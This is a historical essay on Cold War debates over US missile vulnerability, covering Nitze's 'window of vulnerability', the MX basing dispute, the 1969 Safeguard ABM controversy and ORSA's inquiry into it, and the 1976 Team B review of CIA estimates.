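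The measure makes the Soviet advantage look much larger after an attack than before it. In one version of the figures from around 1980, quoted by Podvig, the Soviets could destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing 210 of their 1,400. Each missile carried ten warheads, so 210 missiles could send two warheads to every American silo. The ratio of Soviet to American missiles would rise from about 1.4 to about 12, and the ratio of throw-weight would be higher still.

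In *Foreign Affairs* that April, Jan Lodal, who had worked on arms control for the National Security Council, replied that the ratio of leftover throw-weight was a poor guide to deterrence. Lodal argued that it mattered more whether the surviving American forces could still do what the United States needed. This criticism of the measure seems right, because at a ratio of 12 to 1 the smaller force might be able to destroy 200 cities or only two.

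But it doesn't fully answer Nitze, because he doubted that a president would use the surviving force. Leitenberg identifies this as the real disagreement. McGeorge Bundy, Richard Garwin, Paul Warnke and others argued that no Soviet leader could assume the United States would not retaliate, however many silos it had lost. A more accurate calculation of missile survival would not have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about what frightened people would do.

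Nitze presented another calculation in July 1976, at a meeting of advisers with presidential candidate Jimmy Carter. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, he cited a study which found that American retaliation in the mid-1980s would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. McNamara's threshold had been 20 to 25 percent. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who later became Carter's Secretaries of State and Defense, objected that the estimate was a worst case and depended on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting.

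The choice of measure also affected the results. Evacuating a city can save most of its people but not its factories, so the same retaliatory attack can look feeble when analysts count deaths and much more effective when they count destroyed industry.

The same was true of the public tables that compared the two arsenals. The Soviets led in throw-weight, but the United States had more strategic warheads. Leitenberg adds that, until the 1980s, the United States consistently led on the standard index of a force's ability to destroy hardened targets, which combined accuracy, yield and the number of warheads.

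*Analysis or Propaganda?*, an essay by Michael Salman, Kevin Sullivan and Stephen Van Evera, examined public assessments from 1969 to 1988 and found that they relied heavily on counts of weapons and their characteristics, and much less on whether American forces could carry out their missions after an attack. Leitenberg noticed the same habit but gave a more innocent explanation, that authors fell back on simple tables because nobody outside government knew either side's war plans. Propaganda and lack of information are both plausible explanations, since simple tables are easier to make and also suited people who wanted to show a Soviet lead.

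In about 1976–77, American intelligence adopted Nitze's measure, which compared the forces each side would have left after a nuclear exchange. A 1978 estimate projected that by 1988 about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silos could survive an attack with two warheads per silo, but no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silos could.

### SALT II and the shelters

In October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of their MIRVed missiles. American intelligence judged that their CEP was between 0.12 and 0.15 nautical miles, an accuracy it had not expected until the early or mid-1980s. This new evidence made the silo calculation look much worse. By 1981 the agencies thought that two warheads already had a 75 to 80 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, and that the chance would rise to about 90 percent by the middle of the decade.

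The estimate hurt the SALT II treaty, which Carter signed in 1979. The treaty put only moderate limits on MIRVs and largely preserved the Soviet lead in ICBM throw-weight. Its critics, many of them in the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that Nitze helped lead, argued that it prolonged the window of vulnerability. Carter's advisers thought the treaty would make Congress more willing to pay for new weapons, but Nitze expected the opposite.

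A 1980 essay in The New York Review of Books quoted a former member of the administration who called accepting that missiles could be so accurate "the greatest single mistake" of Carter's defense policy. According to the essay, this concession led to the decision to build the MX and severely weakened the case for the treaty.

Carter approved the MX in 1979, with a plan to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviets would not know which shelters to attack. Nitze had proposed something similar in his 1976 article. At two warheads per shelter, the Soviets would need 9,200 warheads to attack them all. In the second half of the 1970s, American intelligence projected that the Soviet ICBM force would have 6,500 to 9,000. The shelters would therefore work much better if a treaty stopped the Soviets from adding warheads.

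After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, and the Senate never ratified the treaty. Strategic inferiority became a major subject of Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign, as Preble and Ruiz (2026) note in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*.

### Could an attacker trust the calculation?

John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin had already argued in a 1976 article, *Strategic Vulnerability*, that the standard calculation ignored the difficulty of coordinating a huge attack and the damage that early explosions would do to warheads arriving later, called fratricide. Greenwood and Nacht had listed the same problem in 1974, so it was already known when the window of vulnerability became a public issue.

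Bunn and Tsipis later put numbers on these doubts. They started with the 72 percent of silos that two SS-19 warheads apiece would destroy, then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Standard calculation | 72% |
| CEP 10 percent larger than tests suggest | 66% |
| Reliability 10 percent lower | 67% |
| Effective yield 25 percent lower | 66% |
| Silos 20 percent stronger | 68% |
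| Fratricide weakens the second wave | 65% |
| Fratricide, and missiles escape where the first warhead failed | 56% |
| All the unfavorable changes, but no missiles escape | 45% |

The changes were modest. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometers, while many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000. Nobody had exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so American engineers were unsure how strong their silos were.

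Fratricide was harder to estimate. A half-megaton explosion near the ground sucks up thousands of tons of dust and debris. A warhead reentering through the cloud at about six kilometers per second could break up if it hit a particle weighing a few grams. The attacker could wait for the larger pieces to fall, but that could take up to 20 minutes. American missiles could launch in the meantime, because they rise through the dust much more slowly than warheads fall through it. The attacker might keep exploding warheads overhead to stop them, a tactic called pindown, but that would require more warheads.

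The formula also assumes that warheads scatter around the silo. In practice, an error in the map or an unexpected wind may cause a whole group to land to one side. Bunn and Tsipis compared independent errors to 2,000 rolls of a die, where the average hardly varies. A shared error is like a single roll. They calculated that a shift of less than about 100 meters would make little difference, but a larger one could ruin the attack. A planner could not rule out a larger shift from peacetime tests.

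Bunn and Tsipis's 45 percent figure combines several unfavorable assumptions, as McNamara's pessimistic case did, and they acknowledged that such bad luck was unlikely. They used it to show how much success a cautious Soviet planner could count on, not to forecast the result of an attack. The bad case matters more than the average when a decision might destroy the planner's own country. American officials had usually described a nearly flawless Soviet attack to Congress and the public. That assumption was prudent for designing a defense, but it gave a poor idea of how tempting the attack would look to Soviet planners.

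Uncertainty does not make silos safe, because the same errors could favor the attacker, and a government can't plan its defense on the hope that enemy missiles will miss. There were other sound reasons for concern. American submarine missiles of the time were too inaccurate to attack hardened silos, so losing the ICBMs would remove an option that submarines could not replace. Submarines might also become easier to find one day.

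Nitze had worried about vulnerable weapons for years, and a larger American arsenal was not all he wanted. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, written soon after President Nixon resigned in 1974, he recalled that in the late 1950s each side kept most of its nuclear force on a few exposed airfields, so whoever struck first might gain an overwhelming advantage. He thought both countries could remove the danger by scrapping their ICBMs and building thousands of tiny ones, nearly the opposite of the MX, with no more than 200 pounds of throw-weight each. No missile could then destroy more than one silo, and since some would fail, an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed. Nitze did not expect the Soviets to agree.

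### What the Soviet records showed

Podvig later found Soviet accuracy figures for the missiles in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The improved missiles had a CEP of about 350 to 430 meters (0.19 to 0.23 nautical miles), compared with the American estimate of 220 to 280 meters. The tests covered only about 6,300 kilometers, so the missiles may have been less accurate at full range.

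In 1985, American intelligence moved toward the same figure, revising its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles. If the rest of Bunn and Tsipis's standard calculation stays the same, that revision cuts the share of silos destroyed from 79 to 44 percent. The 79 percent figure is close to what the intelligence agencies had reported in 1981.

The agencies also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, which they thought could withstand at least 5,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. According to Kataev's papers, the strongest silos could withstand 1,500 in 1979, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. An American first strike would therefore have left the Soviets with fewer missiles than the agencies believed. Both errors made the comparison of leftover forces look worse for the United States.

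Podvig concludes that the window of vulnerability did not exist, and that even a decade later the Soviets had barely reached the capability attributed to them in 1981. The conclusion is a little strong if it means that the silos were safe, because losing 44 percent of them would still be a disaster, though a much smaller loss than 90 percent. The defenders were right about the direction of Soviet technology, since the Soviets deployed missiles with a CEP of 220 meters in 1988, but the decision to develop those missiles came only in 1983.

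### Did the preference for MX come first?

The Air Force wanted weapons that could destroy enemy nuclear forces long before anyone calculated how vulnerable Minuteman was. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a 1954 speech in which General Nathan Twining, then the Air Force's Chief of Staff, said he preferred disarming an enemy to destroying its population. The speech shows a long-standing doctrine, but not a decision to buy any particular missile.

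Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger's requests in early 1974 are better evidence. Greenwood and Nacht report that he wanted to develop a larger ICBM that would fit in Minuteman silos, as well as a mobile one. American intelligence did not then expect the Soviets to have a significant ability to destroy silos until the mid-to-late 1980s. Schlesinger foresaw that threat, which officials had been warning about since the 1969 dispute over defending Minuteman. But he also objected to the Soviets having such an ability without the United States "being able to pose a comparable threat". Putting a larger missile in a Minuteman silo would help meet that objection but would not protect the missile.

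The argument over where to put the MX made the difference between these two aims obvious. Reagan abandoned Carter's shelter plan in 1981, and in 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, looked for a solution. Podvig notes that the commission reported a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos. In Leitenberg's summary, the commission held that one part of the nuclear force could be vulnerable as long as the others were not, which critics of the "window of vulnerability" argument had been saying for years.

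Officials had justified the MX by the vulnerability of silos, but putting it in Minuteman silos would also have given the Soviets a more valuable target. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that the Soviets could attack each of 100 MX missiles in those silos with one very large warhead and one half-megaton warhead. Even with fratricide and unfavorable conditions, those 200 warheads would destroy about 77 missiles carrying 770 warheads. Against Minuteman under similar conditions, 2,000 Soviet warheads would destroy about 945 U.S. warheads.

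That recommendation makes sense if officials also wanted the MX to threaten Soviet silos or to trade in arms talks, but not if their only aim was to protect land-based missiles. Both were real reasons, and some officials had given them openly. The vulnerability calculation was probably more useful for winning public support and arguing about shelters than for showing that the country needed a ten-warhead missile. There is no good evidence that anyone falsified the accuracy estimates to get the missile.

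The size of the MX program changed in response to the argument, unlike the size of McNamara's missile force. Carter planned 200 missiles, the Scowcroft Commission recommended 100, and in 1985 Congress limited deployment in the silos to 50.

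## Could a professional society judge the missile-defense calculations?

In 1969, several years before anyone spoke of a "window of vulnerability", the Senate argued over how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack. It was deciding whether to pay for Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would use radars and nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. Scientists gave the senators very different numbers, and one scientist then asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) to judge how the others had behaved. ORSA was the professional body for operations research, the mathematical study of how well weapons and other systems work in use.

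### From cities to silos

Safeguard grew out of Sentinel, a light defense of the whole country that McNamara announced in September 1967. In January of that year, the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors had met at the White House. According to Doty's *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972), an essay that leans toward the ABM's critics, they agreed unanimously that a national defense against a Soviet attack would not work. McNamara instead justified Sentinel as protection against a small Chinese attack.

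Congress approved the money with little debate, but then the Army began acquiring sites near large cities. At a January 1969 hearing, recorded in *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, one speaker described protests in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles. The new Nixon administration stopped work to review the program. On March 14 it announced that the system would mainly protect Minuteman silos. Nixon conceded that even a heavy defense of the cities could not prevent catastrophic losses in an all-out Soviet attack.

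*Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, a lobbying group that opposed the ABM, reports that officials privately noted that Sentinel lacked political support. They reasoned that nobody could object to defending the missiles that deterred an attack.

The equipment hardly changed from Sentinel to Safeguard, which Doty calls a regrouping of essentially the same weapons. Early in 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a revised deployment with an option to protect part of the Minuteman force would need an investment of $5.8 billion, compared with $6.0 billion for Sentinel.

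The reason for the purchase changed, but the purchase and its price barely did, which is fairly strong evidence that the purchase was chosen before the reason. The radars are further evidence. Sentinel's radars had to cover large areas, so they were big, expensive and few. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that smaller radars in the missile fields would be a cheaper way to expand the defense of Minuteman, and the department began developing one. Designers who had set out to protect silos would probably have started with smaller radars.

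There are also more innocent explanations. The Soviets were building more SS-9s, their largest ICBM, and people had been arguing about using an ABM to defend Minuteman since at least 1967. A president who inherits working components also has good reason to use them. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, the primary purpose was to give American negotiators leverage in the coming SALT talks. An ABM could provide that leverage even if it would work badly in a war, but the senators heard mainly about the danger to Minuteman.

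### Five percent or 25 percent?

To justify defending the silos, the administration had to show that they would soon be in danger. It suggested that by the mid-1970s the Soviets could have 420 SS-9s, each carrying three five-megaton warheads that could hit separate targets, for a total of 1,260 warheads against about 1,000 silos. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, also used a projection of 500 missiles. *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (The Press, 1969) reported Foster's statement that possibly "fewer than 100" American ICBMs would survive an attack by that force.

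The administration was also selective about secrecy. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported that Nixon said publicly that the "footprints" of the SS-9's multiple warheads happened to match the area of the Minuteman silos. It described this as one of several disclosures of normally secret intelligence meant to help the ABM's chances.

Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned about vulnerable bombers while at RAND in the 1950s, was now a professor at the University of Chicago and Safeguard's leading supporter outside government. Like the Defense Department, he estimated that about 5 percent of the Minuteman force, or about 50 missiles, would survive. On the other side, George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had run weapons evaluation at the Institute for Defense Analyses, estimated that at least 25 percent, or 250 missiles, would survive.

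Much of the argument was about reprogramming, or noticing that a missile has failed and sending another to the same target. To see why this mattered, suppose that 80 percent of Soviet missiles work and that a working warhead has a 95 percent chance of destroying its target silo. (These inputs are illustrative, although Doty reports that Wohlstetter assumed a 95 percent chance for a single warhead.) The overall chance of destroying the silo is then 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent.

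Without reprogramming, the Soviets can aim one warhead at every silo and a second at 260 of them. Of the 740 silos that face one warhead, 24 percent survive, or about 178. Of the 260 that face two, 0.24² or about 6 percent survive, which is 15, for a total of 193. Most of the 260 extra warheads are wasted, because the Soviets have to choose their targets in advance and the first warhead would have destroyed about three-quarters of those silos.

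With perfect reprogramming, the Soviets save the extra warheads until they know where others have failed. About 1,008 of the 1,260 warheads work, just enough to put one on every silo. Five percent of silos withstand a working warhead, so about 50 survive.

The same method shows what other assumptions would do:

| Attack on 1,000 silos | Silos that survive |
|---|---|
| 1,260 warheads, no reprogramming | 193 |
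| 1,260 warheads, every failure replaced | 50 |
| 1,260 warheads, 15 percent of failures not replaced | About 80 |
| 2,000 warheads, two per silo, no reprogramming | 58 |
| 1,260 warheads, no reprogramming, and a working warhead has an 87 percent chance | 249 |

In this example, reprogramming is worth slightly more to the Soviets than another 740 warheads. In the last row, lowering one probability from 95 to 87 percent gives roughly Rathjens's figure, and nobody could have measured that difference for a Soviet missile six years in the future. Doty says high school mathematics was enough for the whole calculation, and that the two men would have agreed if they had used the same assumptions.

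Richard Garwin, a physicist who was on the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1969, doubted that the Soviets could depend on reprogramming in a surprise attack. They would have to detect each failure, choose a standby missile and give it a new target, all within seconds. In a letter published in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters to ORSA's journal, he noted that the United States had considered a similar scheme for Minuteman and rejected it, and that an SS-9 might need hours of adjustment before it could attack a new set of targets. He thought a cautious Soviet planner would simply want two warheads for every silo.

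According to the Federation of American Scientists, Wohlstetter raised reprogramming in testimony in April, and Foster adopted it in a speech on May 12, two months after Nixon announced Safeguard. If the federation is right that reprogramming was the crucial assumption, the administration found a large part of its argument after making its decision.

Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, who replied to Garwin in the same collection of letters, denied that reprogramming was crucial. They pointed out that Wohlstetter had also presented a calculation without it, in which each SS-9 carried more one-megaton warheads, and that the results were essentially the same. This is a good answer to the claim that everything depended on reprogramming, but it replaces one assumption about future Soviet engineering with another.

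Both estimates were probably too low for 1975. Rathjens wrote in late 1971 that he would now raise his estimate, because the Soviets seemed less likely to fit the whole SS-9 force with effective multiple warheads in time. The Soviets did not deploy their first MIRVed missile until 1974.

### The society's inquiry

Safeguard survived its critical Senate vote in August 1969, 51 to 50. On November 8 Wohlstetter, an ORSA member, asked the society to examine the professional conduct of the system's opponents. ORSA agreed within days, and on November 14 it invited Rathjens and two of his MIT colleagues, the physicist Steven Weinberg and the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner, to take part. They refused because they were not members and Wohlstetter, their chief opponent, was.

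In his letter, Wohlstetter recommended that the society examine Minuteman's vulnerability and said it need not consider the "entire range of issues". The committee followed that suggestion closely. The federation complained that the society later published only about a fifth of the letter, which hid how far Wohlstetter had set the agenda. Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, answered that the society had sent the full text to the three MIT scientists at the start.

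Miser was also one of the committee's six members, whom *Ethics in the practice of operations research* (Engel, 2001) lists as the report's authors. The federation reports that another member, H. M. Berger, had been a Defense Department official during the ABM debate, and that Rathjens had once removed Berger from a responsible position at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Berger may have been fair, but no court would have let someone with that history judge Rathjens.

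The society published the report in September 1971. It began with about ten pages of general guidelines for analysts. A 63-page appendix on the ABM debate found many faults in the critics' work and was largely favorable to Wohlstetter's. The governing council had voted eight to five to release the report, and two of the eight had helped write it. (Miser and the federation both count 13 council members, while Doty counts 12.) The five opponents argued that the society should not take on the "quasi-judicial function" of investigating individuals. The council adopted the guidelines as the society's position but did not endorse the appendix in the same way, a distinction that was easy to miss in a newspaper story.

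Politicians used the report immediately. Senator Henry Jackson, a strong supporter of Safeguard, put the whole appendix into the Congressional Record. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, wrote to the society's president, Robert Machol, that the society had performed a "magnificent service". Rumsfeld was disappointed that the weekly magazines had not covered the report and suggested that follow-up work might help.

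Philip Morse, the society's first president, protested in the Boston Globe that the report made ORSA look promilitary. He threatened to leave if most members approved of it. Doty found that, among the specialists he knew, all but one of the ABM's supporters liked the report and all of the ABM's opponents criticized it. The inquiry apparently changed few experts' minds.

### The case for the report

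Some of the committee's criticisms went beyond arithmetic. It found no basis for Wiesner's public statement that he was using the official Defense Department kill probability and Foster was not. It also criticized Wiesner, Rathjens and Weinberg for charging the cost of all 12 planned Safeguard sites to the defense of Minuteman, although the system had other purposes. *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, an extract from the Congressional Record, reprints a column by Joseph Alsop, who had earlier promoted the missile gap. Alsop highlighted the committee's finding that Rathjens had left out data that would have substantially weakened his case.

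A senator could not easily have caught any of this. Calling a number official gives it authority whether or not it is right. The mistake would matter even if Safeguard was a bad system. Rathjens admitted one error. He had accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviets could replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had apparently assumed that they could not replace 15 percent of the failures.

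Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long study of the 1969 debate, agreed that Rathjens had at first overstated his case. But he noted that the committee did not mention Rathjens's public retreat two months before the Senate vote. Margolis thought many of the committee's other criticisms were nitpicking. For example, it disputed whether Rathjens had misread a chart, though the supposed error did not affect his estimate.

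Paul Gottfried, an ORSA member, gave the best argument for holding an inquiry at all. Scientists who testify to Congress or write in newspapers rely on their professional reputations, but nobody referees what they say, and other specialists may be the only people able to check it. Gottfried did not think it mattered that the critics were outside the society. This seems right as far as criticism goes, since a statistician can point out a statistical mistake in a biologist's work without the biologist's permission.

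The procedure was harder to defend. The society sent drafts to the people it criticized and offered to publish their replies. But it judged the testimony by standards it wrote afterward, which made even Robert Kaiser, a member who supported the inquiry, uncomfortable. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist whom the committee also criticized, heard nothing about the investigation until he received the report.

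Hardly anyone objected to the guidelines themselves, which asked analysts to make their work available to opponents and to check how much their results changed with their assumptions. Wagner (1972), in *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*, called them cogent. Doty and several other critics of the appendix thought they were sound.

### Would Safeguard work?

Rathjens had conceded to the Senate that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s. His main argument was that Safeguard would do "very, very little" to help. As Doty observed, the system's supporters concentrated on whether Minuteman needed a defense, and its opponents on whether Safeguard could provide one. The committee examined mainly the first question, so it left out most of the opponents' case.

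Garwin explained that the second question was important because Safeguard was useful only if the number of SS-9s fell within a certain range. With fewer, enough Minuteman missiles would survive without any defense, and with more, the Soviets would overwhelm Safeguard. If the range was about 10 percent wide, the Soviets could hardly have built a force that fell inside it even if they had tried. They could also use smaller missiles to destroy the two radars on which the defense of Minuteman depended. Doty thought the committee should have told its readers that a force of about 500 SS-9s made the best possible case for Safeguard. The committee's own guidelines recommended that kind of check.

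Hoeber and McGarvey replied that the United States could expand Safeguard if the Soviets built more missiles. But Congress was voting on the system as proposed, which Garwin compared to a 200-foot rope sold to a climber for a 300-foot descent. In 1970 Laird himself told Congress that the threat could turn out to be "considerably larger than the Safeguard defense is designed to handle". Hoeber and McGarvey also pointed out that Garwin's assumptions about the Soviets were inconsistent. When he discussed the threat to Minuteman, he limited them to clumsy three-warhead missiles, but when he discussed Safeguard, he assumed they could fit a few SS-9s with very many warheads. This was a fair criticism, though the administration tended to do the reverse, assuming more capable Soviet missiles when it discussed Minuteman than when it discussed Safeguard.

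The committee's standard of proof was also uneven. Supporters had to show one reasonable set of future conditions in which an ABM was desirable, while opponents had to show that it was undesirable in every such set, which nobody could do. R. Stanley La Vallee, who otherwise approved of the inquiry, told the journal that this put too much of the burden on one side. The committee had similarly wanted critics like Panofsky, who doubted that the Soviets could use submarine missiles to pin Minuteman down in its silos, to consider every reasonable tactic and prove that each would fail. Yet it spent about nine pages suggesting how the Soviets might carry out reprogramming.

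It also missed evidence about the order of events. Garwin reported that Foster had told a Senate committee that he discussed Safeguard with the President's Science Advisory Committee before the decision. Garwin, who was a member, said that Foster brought it to them on March 17, three days after Nixon's announcement. If Garwin was right, Foster's statement was at least as serious as Wiesner's claim about the official number, because it implied that independent scientists had reviewed the decision beforehand.

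Douglas Brooks, an operations analyst, thought both sides had used the wrong measure of effectiveness. The calculations were meant to decide how much extra protection Minuteman needed in a force that also included bombers and submarines. Once analysts counted the submarines, Brooks argued, small differences in Minuteman's survival had "no real significance". He accused the committee of the "cardinal sin" of operations research, choosing an inappropriate framework. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, answered that the committee knew Minuteman was only part of the picture but could not have investigated all the testimony. The committee acknowledged in the appendix's last two pages that the debate had not dealt with this basic issue. It understandably limited its work, but it could have chosen a narrower question that did not favor one side.

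Morse doubted that any committee of analysts could have settled the matter. He had directed the Navy's operations research group in World War II and found that weapons in combat were usually about a third as effective as their designers predicted. Even careful calculations could be wrong by a factor of ten until data from battle corrected the assumptions. The difference between 5 and 25 percent was therefore well within ordinary error. Morse thought it should be argued as a question of judgment and experience, which members of Congress could assess as well as any technical specialist. He may have been too confident about Congress, since the senators had no way to know that Wiesner's "official" figure wasn't official.

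Doty suggested that congressional committees check such claims earlier by hiring a small, balanced panel of technical consultants who agreed to stay out of the public debate. The panel would help choose witnesses, question them at the hearing and demand written answers. It could have corrected the false claims on both sides before the vote, whereas ORSA's report appeared two years afterward.

A decade later, Machol (1982) still defended the ABM debate, calling it in *The ORSA Guidelines Report* the first time that the technological arguments in such a decision had been fully explored in public. But the society did not turn its guidelines into a lasting code. In 1994 *Model World*, an article in one of the profession's journals, criticized ORSA for still having no code of ethics.

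## Did Team B correct the intelligence estimates or bias them?

In 1976 the CIA gave three panels of outside experts access to its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces, to see whether their conclusions would differ from the official estimates. Officials called the panels Team B and the agencies' analysts Team A. "Team B" now usually refers to the most controversial panel, which studied Soviet objectives under Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard.

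### The buildup the agencies missed

The critics of the estimates had good reason to complain, because the agencies underestimated Soviet missiles for much of the 1960s after overestimating them during the missile gap. An annex to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) traces the mistake year by year. In 1964 the agencies did not believe the Soviets aimed to match the United States in long-range missiles and bombers. A year later they suggested that Soviet planners might not have set clear goals for the early 1970s. By 1967 the number of Soviet ICBM launchers had tripled in two years, and in 1968 the agencies expected it to pass the American total shortly.

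In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had defended Safeguard five years earlier, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployments. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former official of the US arms control agency, describes the accusation and the campaign conservatives then waged against the estimates. Her 1993 essay appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994), along with one by the historian John Prados.

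Wohlstetter was right about the ICBMs of the 1960s, but "systematically" is too strong for the estimates as a whole. Team B wanted to show that the agencies played down the threat, yet in its own review of shorter-range bombers and missiles, the forecast for bombers was too low, while those for missiles were about right or too high:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1964: medium-range bombers would fall from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970 | The Soviets still had 650 in 1976 |
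| 1965: 350–700 medium- and intermediate-range missiles in 1970–75 | Almost 600 in 1976 |
| 1966: a new intermediate-range missile as early as 1968 | It appeared in 1974 |
| 1969: "substantial numbers" of the SS-14 missile | The Soviets never deployed them |

The agencies had also largely corrected their missile counts by the time Wohlstetter made the charge. Team B acknowledged that the estimates of 1973 to 1975 described the Soviet missile programs more accurately, but thought they still understated the missiles' accuracy and the purpose behind them.

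*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft internal CIA review, examined the causes of the error and found that analysts in the late 1960s had relied on the age of the missiles, the length of the existing programs and the cost of competing ones. These all suggested that the buildup would soon level off, but the analysts had little evidence of what Soviet arms factories could produce. A participant at one Team B meeting, whose name the CIA has deleted from the minutes, offered the alternative explanation that periods of underestimation follow periods of overestimation. Analysts who remembered the missile gap may well have been reluctant to predict another Soviet buildup.

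One agency, the Air Force, did better. In a 1966 footnote, it forecast that the Soviets would not accept inferiority and were determined to end it. The Air Force was also the service that had held longest to the claim of a missile gap. Its success does not show that its methods had improved, because a service that nearly always predicts a large buildup will be right when one occurs.

### How the experiment came about

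The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of private citizens who reviewed intelligence for the White House. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, a retired admiral, asked President Ford on its behalf to authorize a "competitive analysis" of the Soviet threat. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, told Ford he could not see how an improvised group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies could. He proposed that the board first examine an estimate already under way.

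The physicist Edward Teller and John Foster, who had made the Pentagon's case for Safeguard, were two of the board's main advocates for the plan. George Carver, a senior CIA official, pointed out that both already disagreed with some of the agencies' judgments and warned that the plan might look like a proposal for another organization "which might reach conclusions more compatible with their thinking".

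The board examined the estimate, found weaknesses in it and repeated its request in April 1976. By then George Bush had replaced Colby. Bush's senior analysts opposed the experiment, but he checked with the White House and approved it on May 26 with the note "Let her fly!!"

Cahn sees this as an attempt to placate the Republican right. Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the presidential nomination and attacking détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union. Ford had stopped using the word "détente" in March. The politics may explain why the White House agreed, but not why the board asked, since it had made the same proposal months before the primaries.

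### Three panels

Members of the board helped choose the panels. One panel studied Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft, another studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and Pipes's panel studied the objectives behind the Soviet military effort as a whole.

The minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) include a September progress report from the two technical panels. Roland Herbst, speaking for the accuracy panel, explained that nobody could work out a missile's accuracy from its design, because accuracy depended on the quality of the guidance system. The panel had no data on the guidance systems of the SS-18 and SS-19, the most worrying missiles, but still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the agencies estimated. The air-defense panel thought the Soviets could reduce an attacking bomber force to perhaps 10 or 15 percent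 of its original size, but said it had too much data to evaluate in the time available.

Pipes's panel included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and William Van Cleave, a professor at the University of Southern California. Its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, who was then at the arms control agency. Team B said openly that the organizers had chosen analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. Their job was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested. They had 12 weeks, and warned readers that the haste had left flaws.

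At the panel's first meeting, on August 18, the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including the assumption that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. The panel's library of documents would not be ready until the following week. Some members already knew the estimates well and may have been drawing on years of reading, but the panel settled on its central criticism before it began its review.

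On October 20 the Boston Globe published an account of the exercise that Cahn traces to at least one Team B member. According to the CIA's minutes, Pipes discussed in early December how to get the report to a wider audience, including through unclassified articles and a Freedom of Information Act request. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit the panel. Bush, who had been furious about the first leak, later agreed to meet a New York Times reporter, and on December 26 Team B was the paper's lead story.

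### The Senate committee's verdict

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) summarizes a longer classified inquiry. The committee's staff read the documents, reviewed the estimates back to 1959 and interviewed people on both sides. The committee did not try to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union.

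It found that outside review was legitimate and would have improved past estimates. It rated the two technical panels most highly, because they had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts and "clearly made a constructive contribution". It found that Pipes's panel had made some useful technical criticisms, but that there was little give-and-take on the larger questions. The panel's members held similar views, so the outcome was "predetermined". The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the new one.

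The committee also blamed the agencies. They had sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents, and had supervised Pipes's panel loosely. Their own estimate discussed Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. They had also let others cast them as "doves", although their analysts held a wide range of views. The committee thought both sides focused too much on military hardware and too little on the rest of the world. The leaks had made matters worse by putting a garbled and one-sided version in the newspapers, and the committee could not establish who was responsible. It rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees".

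It recommended more outside reviews, but by broadly representative groups under stricter supervision. It wrote that policymakers "must define the questions, not the answers". It said estimates should state disagreements openly, give the assumptions and evidence behind each view, and note where they departed from earlier estimates. It also proposed that a group of estimators replace the individual officers who managed the estimates.

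Gary Hart, a Democrat and one of three senators who added their own views, thought the committee had been too gentle. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He noted that the normal process already allowed dissent and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA or the State Department did. Hart accepted that worst-case estimates had value but thought the main estimate should describe what was likely to happen.

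Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the choice of members. He argued that if the purpose was to find out why the estimates had gone wrong, it made sense to recruit people who had disagreed with them, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited skeptics of the missile gap. People who disliked a panel's findings would always call it unrepresentative, he said, so the fair test was how well each side predicted and explained events.

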